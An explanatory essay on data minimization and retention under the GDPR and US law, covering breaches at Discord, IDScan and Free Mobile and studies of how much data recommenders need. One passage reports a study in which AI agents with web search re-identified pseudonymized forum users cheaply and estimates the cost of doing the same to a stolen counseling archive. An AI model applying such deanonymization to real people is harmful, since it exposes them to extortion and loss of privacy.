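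The fall in computing is a further reason for caution. If companies had deleted only data they never used, their computing should hardly have changed. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies gave up data they were working with. Companies may have kept their forgotten archives, which are the data an organization can most easily do without and the kind that did so much harm in the Latitude breach.

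If the number of personal records did fall by the full 23%, that would offset a 29% rise in the frequency of breaches in the simple model of expected loss. This benefit is real but much smaller than that of cutting retention from 20 years to 7.

The GDPR raised the cost of using data by an estimated 22.4% on average. Because data is a small part of most companies' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, or about €18.1 billion a year across the industries studied. These figures exclude multinational companies, any effect on innovation, and the value of the privacy people gained.

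The GDPR made most organizations report breaches to a regulator, generally within 72 hours, so the number reported would have risen after 2018 even if thefts had fallen. Comparing breach counts from before and after that year therefore wouldn't show whether the law reduced theft. A better test would use evidence that doesn't depend on victims' reports, such as the age and quantity of stolen European data that criminals offer for sale.

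### How much data a service needs

Companies often justify keeping large amounts of data by arguing that their products need it. Biega and colleagues tested this for systems that recommend films. They took film ratings from about 2,500 people and, for 30% of them, hid most of their ratings from the system. They then measured how far the system's predictions were from the actual ratings.

The table shows the results when the researchers randomly chose which ratings to keep. The nearest-neighbor method looks for people with similar tastes. Matrix factorization reduces each person's tastes to 30 numbers.

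| Ratings kept per person | Average share of data withheld | Rise in error, nearest neighbor | Rise in error, matrix factorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 79% | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | 90% | 11% | 3% |
| 3 | 96% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 99% | 16% | 7% |

On average, a system could do without four fifths of a person's ratings and hardly get worse. But recommendations got much worse for some people, and the researchers mostly could not predict which ones. A company that has to keep recommendations good for every user can delete much less data than one that only has to maintain average quality.

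The system had also learned from the complete histories of the other 70% of users. A company that copied this design would still hold most of its data, and a thief could steal those users' full histories. The experiment shows that a service can serve new customers well with little data about them once it has a lot of data about other people.

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest part of each user's history that kept recommendations almost as good as before, so the amount varied from person to person. They used two film datasets and one song dataset, and the table gives the range of the best results across the three.

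| Loss of quality allowed | Data kept, EASE (a stronger method) | Data kept, ItemKNN (a simpler one) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 49% to 67% | 16% to 49% |
| None | 98% to 99% | 88% to nearly 100% |

The amount of "necessary" data therefore depends heavily on how much loss a company must tolerate, and the GDPR gives no figure. A company that wants to keep everything has an obvious reason to argue for zero, and a regulator would struggle to prove that 2% is fairer.

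The company also has to collect a user's full history before it can use the method to choose what to drop, and the method may run the recommendation system thousands of times for one user. Dropping data reduces what a later thief can take. Collecting less at the start would avoid the risk of holding the full history at all, but the company would have to guess which data will turn out to be useful.

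### When the remaining data still identifies people

*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) reports that 81% of the entries in the records of 11,162 bank customers could be removed with a loss of only 2% in accuracy for a model trained to predict how customers respond to a marketing call. But deleting data protects people less than expected if the remaining data still reveals who they are.

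They then tried to identify people in the reduced data. Removing whole records worked well because the people in those records were no longer in the data, but removing the same fields from everyone worked badly because a single distinctive field can be enough to identify someone. On a second dataset, of handwritten digits, most minimization methods left the risk of re-identification close to its maximum even after removing about 80% of the data.

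This attack was close to a worst case because it assumed that the attacker already had the complete original records and only needed to match each one to its reduced version. A thief normally knows much less, but a criminal who has bought data from several earlier breaches may be able to use one set of stolen records to identify people in another.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that when they prioritized removing the fields with the most distinctive values, the risk of re-identification on the digits fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. For example, a school would protect its students much more by deleting only their health card numbers than by deleting ten fields of general information and keeping those numbers.

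Pseudonymized text is harder to protect because clues to a person's identity are spread through the sentences. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people who wrote such text. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, had a model summarize each person's posts, and removed names, links and account handles. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

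The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost at most about $6. The researchers say the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would and that the main change is the cost.

People who link to their real names probably take less care to hide than most people do, so the success rate would be lower for truly anonymous accounts. In a more realistic test, the researchers used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. They believe the agent identified nine of the 33 people it tried, though they had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain.

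Lermen and colleagues studied public posts, but a thief could use the same method on a stolen archive of counseling notes or support chats that lists clients only by number. Trying to name 10,000 people would cost at most $40,000, which an extortionist might recover from a handful of them. Replacing names with codes is still worthwhile because it keeps casual readers from identifying clients and raises the thief's costs. But it does not justify keeping a sensitive archive indefinitely. Pseudonymized data is still personal data under the GDPR, so the storage limit still applies.

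### Laws that require organizations to keep data

Article 17 has broad exceptions. An organization doesn't have to delete data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim.

| Source of the duty | What organizations must keep | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU money-laundering rules | Identity checks and transaction records | Generally five years after the customer leaves |
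| French accounting rules | Data that supports the accounts | Ten years |
| Lawsuits | Evidence that may be relevant | Until the case or the court's order ends |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs from high-risk AI systems | At least six months |

Latitude's duty to keep records for seven years came from Australian anti-money-laundering rules, while OpenAI had to keep deleted chats because of a court order in a lawsuit. Such duties usually cover only certain records, but an organization has to sort its data before it can delete the rest. Free Mobile hadn't done so, and it kept everything to meet a duty to keep accounting records.

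The AI Act's logging rule applies to systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The logs should help investigators find out what a system did and who used it. Logs kept for as long as the rule requires would probably have shown who was in PowerSchool's systems before the known theft. But a log that copied every applicant's file would give thieves more data to steal, so a company would do better to record only the time, the user and a reference number.

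Telecom companies also have to keep data for the authorities. In France, internet providers hold data that links internet addresses to subscribers, and the regulator Arcom uses it to warn people whose connections are used for piracy. On April 30, 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled that this system breaks European law, partly because it doesn't make providers store the data separately (*Protecting copyright from piracy*, 2026). The court also objected that Arcom could link the data to people more than twice without a judge's permission. It ordered the government to fix both problems.

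The ruling was based on privacy, but separate storage also helps against theft. A thief who copies a list of internet addresses learns little without the list of subscribers. The two lists also need separate logins, because a thief with one employee's password could otherwise open both and rejoin them.

### Identity documents and age checks

Laws that restrict what children can see or buy create another reason to collect data. A website that has to check a visitor's age may ask for a photo of a passport or driver's license, which also shows a name, a birth date, a document number and often an address.

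In October 2025 Discord disclosed that someone had broken into 5CA, a customer service company it used, to extort money from Discord. The identity photos of about 70,000 users may have been exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). 5CA used the photos to review appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age. Fortune (2026) describes the victims as people who had complied with Discord's age-verification requirements.

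The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be about 29 photos for each of the 70,000 users Discord counted, far more than anyone would send for an appeal, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and companies often undercount at first.

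Once someone decides an age appeal, the photo is no longer needed. Discord hasn't published how old the photos were, but if the 70,000 had built up evenly over six months and each appeal took a week, deleting each photo after the decision would have left about 2,700 to steal. A user who appealed again could resend the photo.

A much larger theft in 2026 shows the limits of deletion. IDScan, an American company, checks identity documents for businesses such as entertainment venues, car rental companies and cannabis shops. Staff scan a customer's license at the door, and the scan goes to IDScan's cloud. The company has told state authorities that hackers stole at least 13 to 15 million driver's licenses (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*).

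Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reports that a Russian-linked criminal marketplace had advertised access to more than 153 million license scans. Both numbers could be right if each license appears about 11 times, since people go back to the same bars. Or the sellers may have inflated their figure. IDScan was still investigating in September.

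IDScan confirmed that the breach lasted at least several months. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) reports that it lasted over a year and that the hackers watched scans arrive. If they did, a 30-day retention limit would have protected only people who had last shown their license more than a month before the break-in.

Not storing the scan would have worked better. A doorman needs to know whether a customer is old enough, so the scanner could read the birth date, show a green or red light, and delete the data. A venue that has to prove to an inspector that it checks ages could save the time and result of each check without a name. A hacker who controlled the scanner could still read each license as it was scanned, but would have to compromise scanners at many venues instead of one central store. A car rental company, by contrast, may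 need the license number until the car is returned and any accident claims are settled.

Discord and IDScan both held documents for checks that somebody else had asked for. A law that requires age checks could limit this risk by forbidding companies to keep the document after the check. Without such a rule, a company worried about proving its compliance will tend to keep the document.

### Rules in the United States

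The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Demirer and colleagues describe the US approach as consumer protection and contrast it with the European system, which places ongoing duties on anyone who holds personal data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated keeping data needlessly as such a practice. Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, had a breach in 2020 that exposed data on millions of people. Some of that data came from former customers, and Blackbaud had kept it for years. In 2024 the FTC ordered the company to delete data it no longer needed and to publish a retention schedule. The order binds only Blackbaud, although other companies can read it as a warning.

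New York's financial regulator requires banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to regularly dispose of private information they no longer need, except where the way a company stores the information makes selective deletion impractical. The exception is understandable for old systems, but those are often the least secure, and it benefits companies that never sorted their files. The regulation also requires companies to keep certain security records for three years and certain transaction records for five.

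Ganesh and colleagues quote an extract from California's privacy law that forbids businesses to collect additional categories of personal information without telling people, so a longer privacy notice can permit more collection. The state also requires collection and retention to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and businesses must disclose how long they keep each category or how they decide. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, limits collection to what a company reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer has asked for, so a company can't justify asking for a birth date just by disclosing that it collects one.

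### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would keep the principles of minimization and storage limitation. But organizations would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The package needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

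Fewer reports would save work for small organizations that misdirect an email, but would also give regulators fewer chances to discover that a company has kept too much data. Leaks led CNIL to the old files at Free Mobile and Sergic.

The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal only for an organization that had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the people concerned, even if another organization could identify them. A research company holding coded patient records without the key might then be free to keep them indefinitely. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change.

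AI makes this definition of personal data unstable. Whether an organization could reasonably identify someone depends partly on the cost, and Lermen and colleagues reduced that cost to a few dollars for people who had written enough about themselves. A file could fall outside the law when a company receives it and come under the law two years later because a better model has appeared. A thief could ignore the definition and try to identify everyone in the file.
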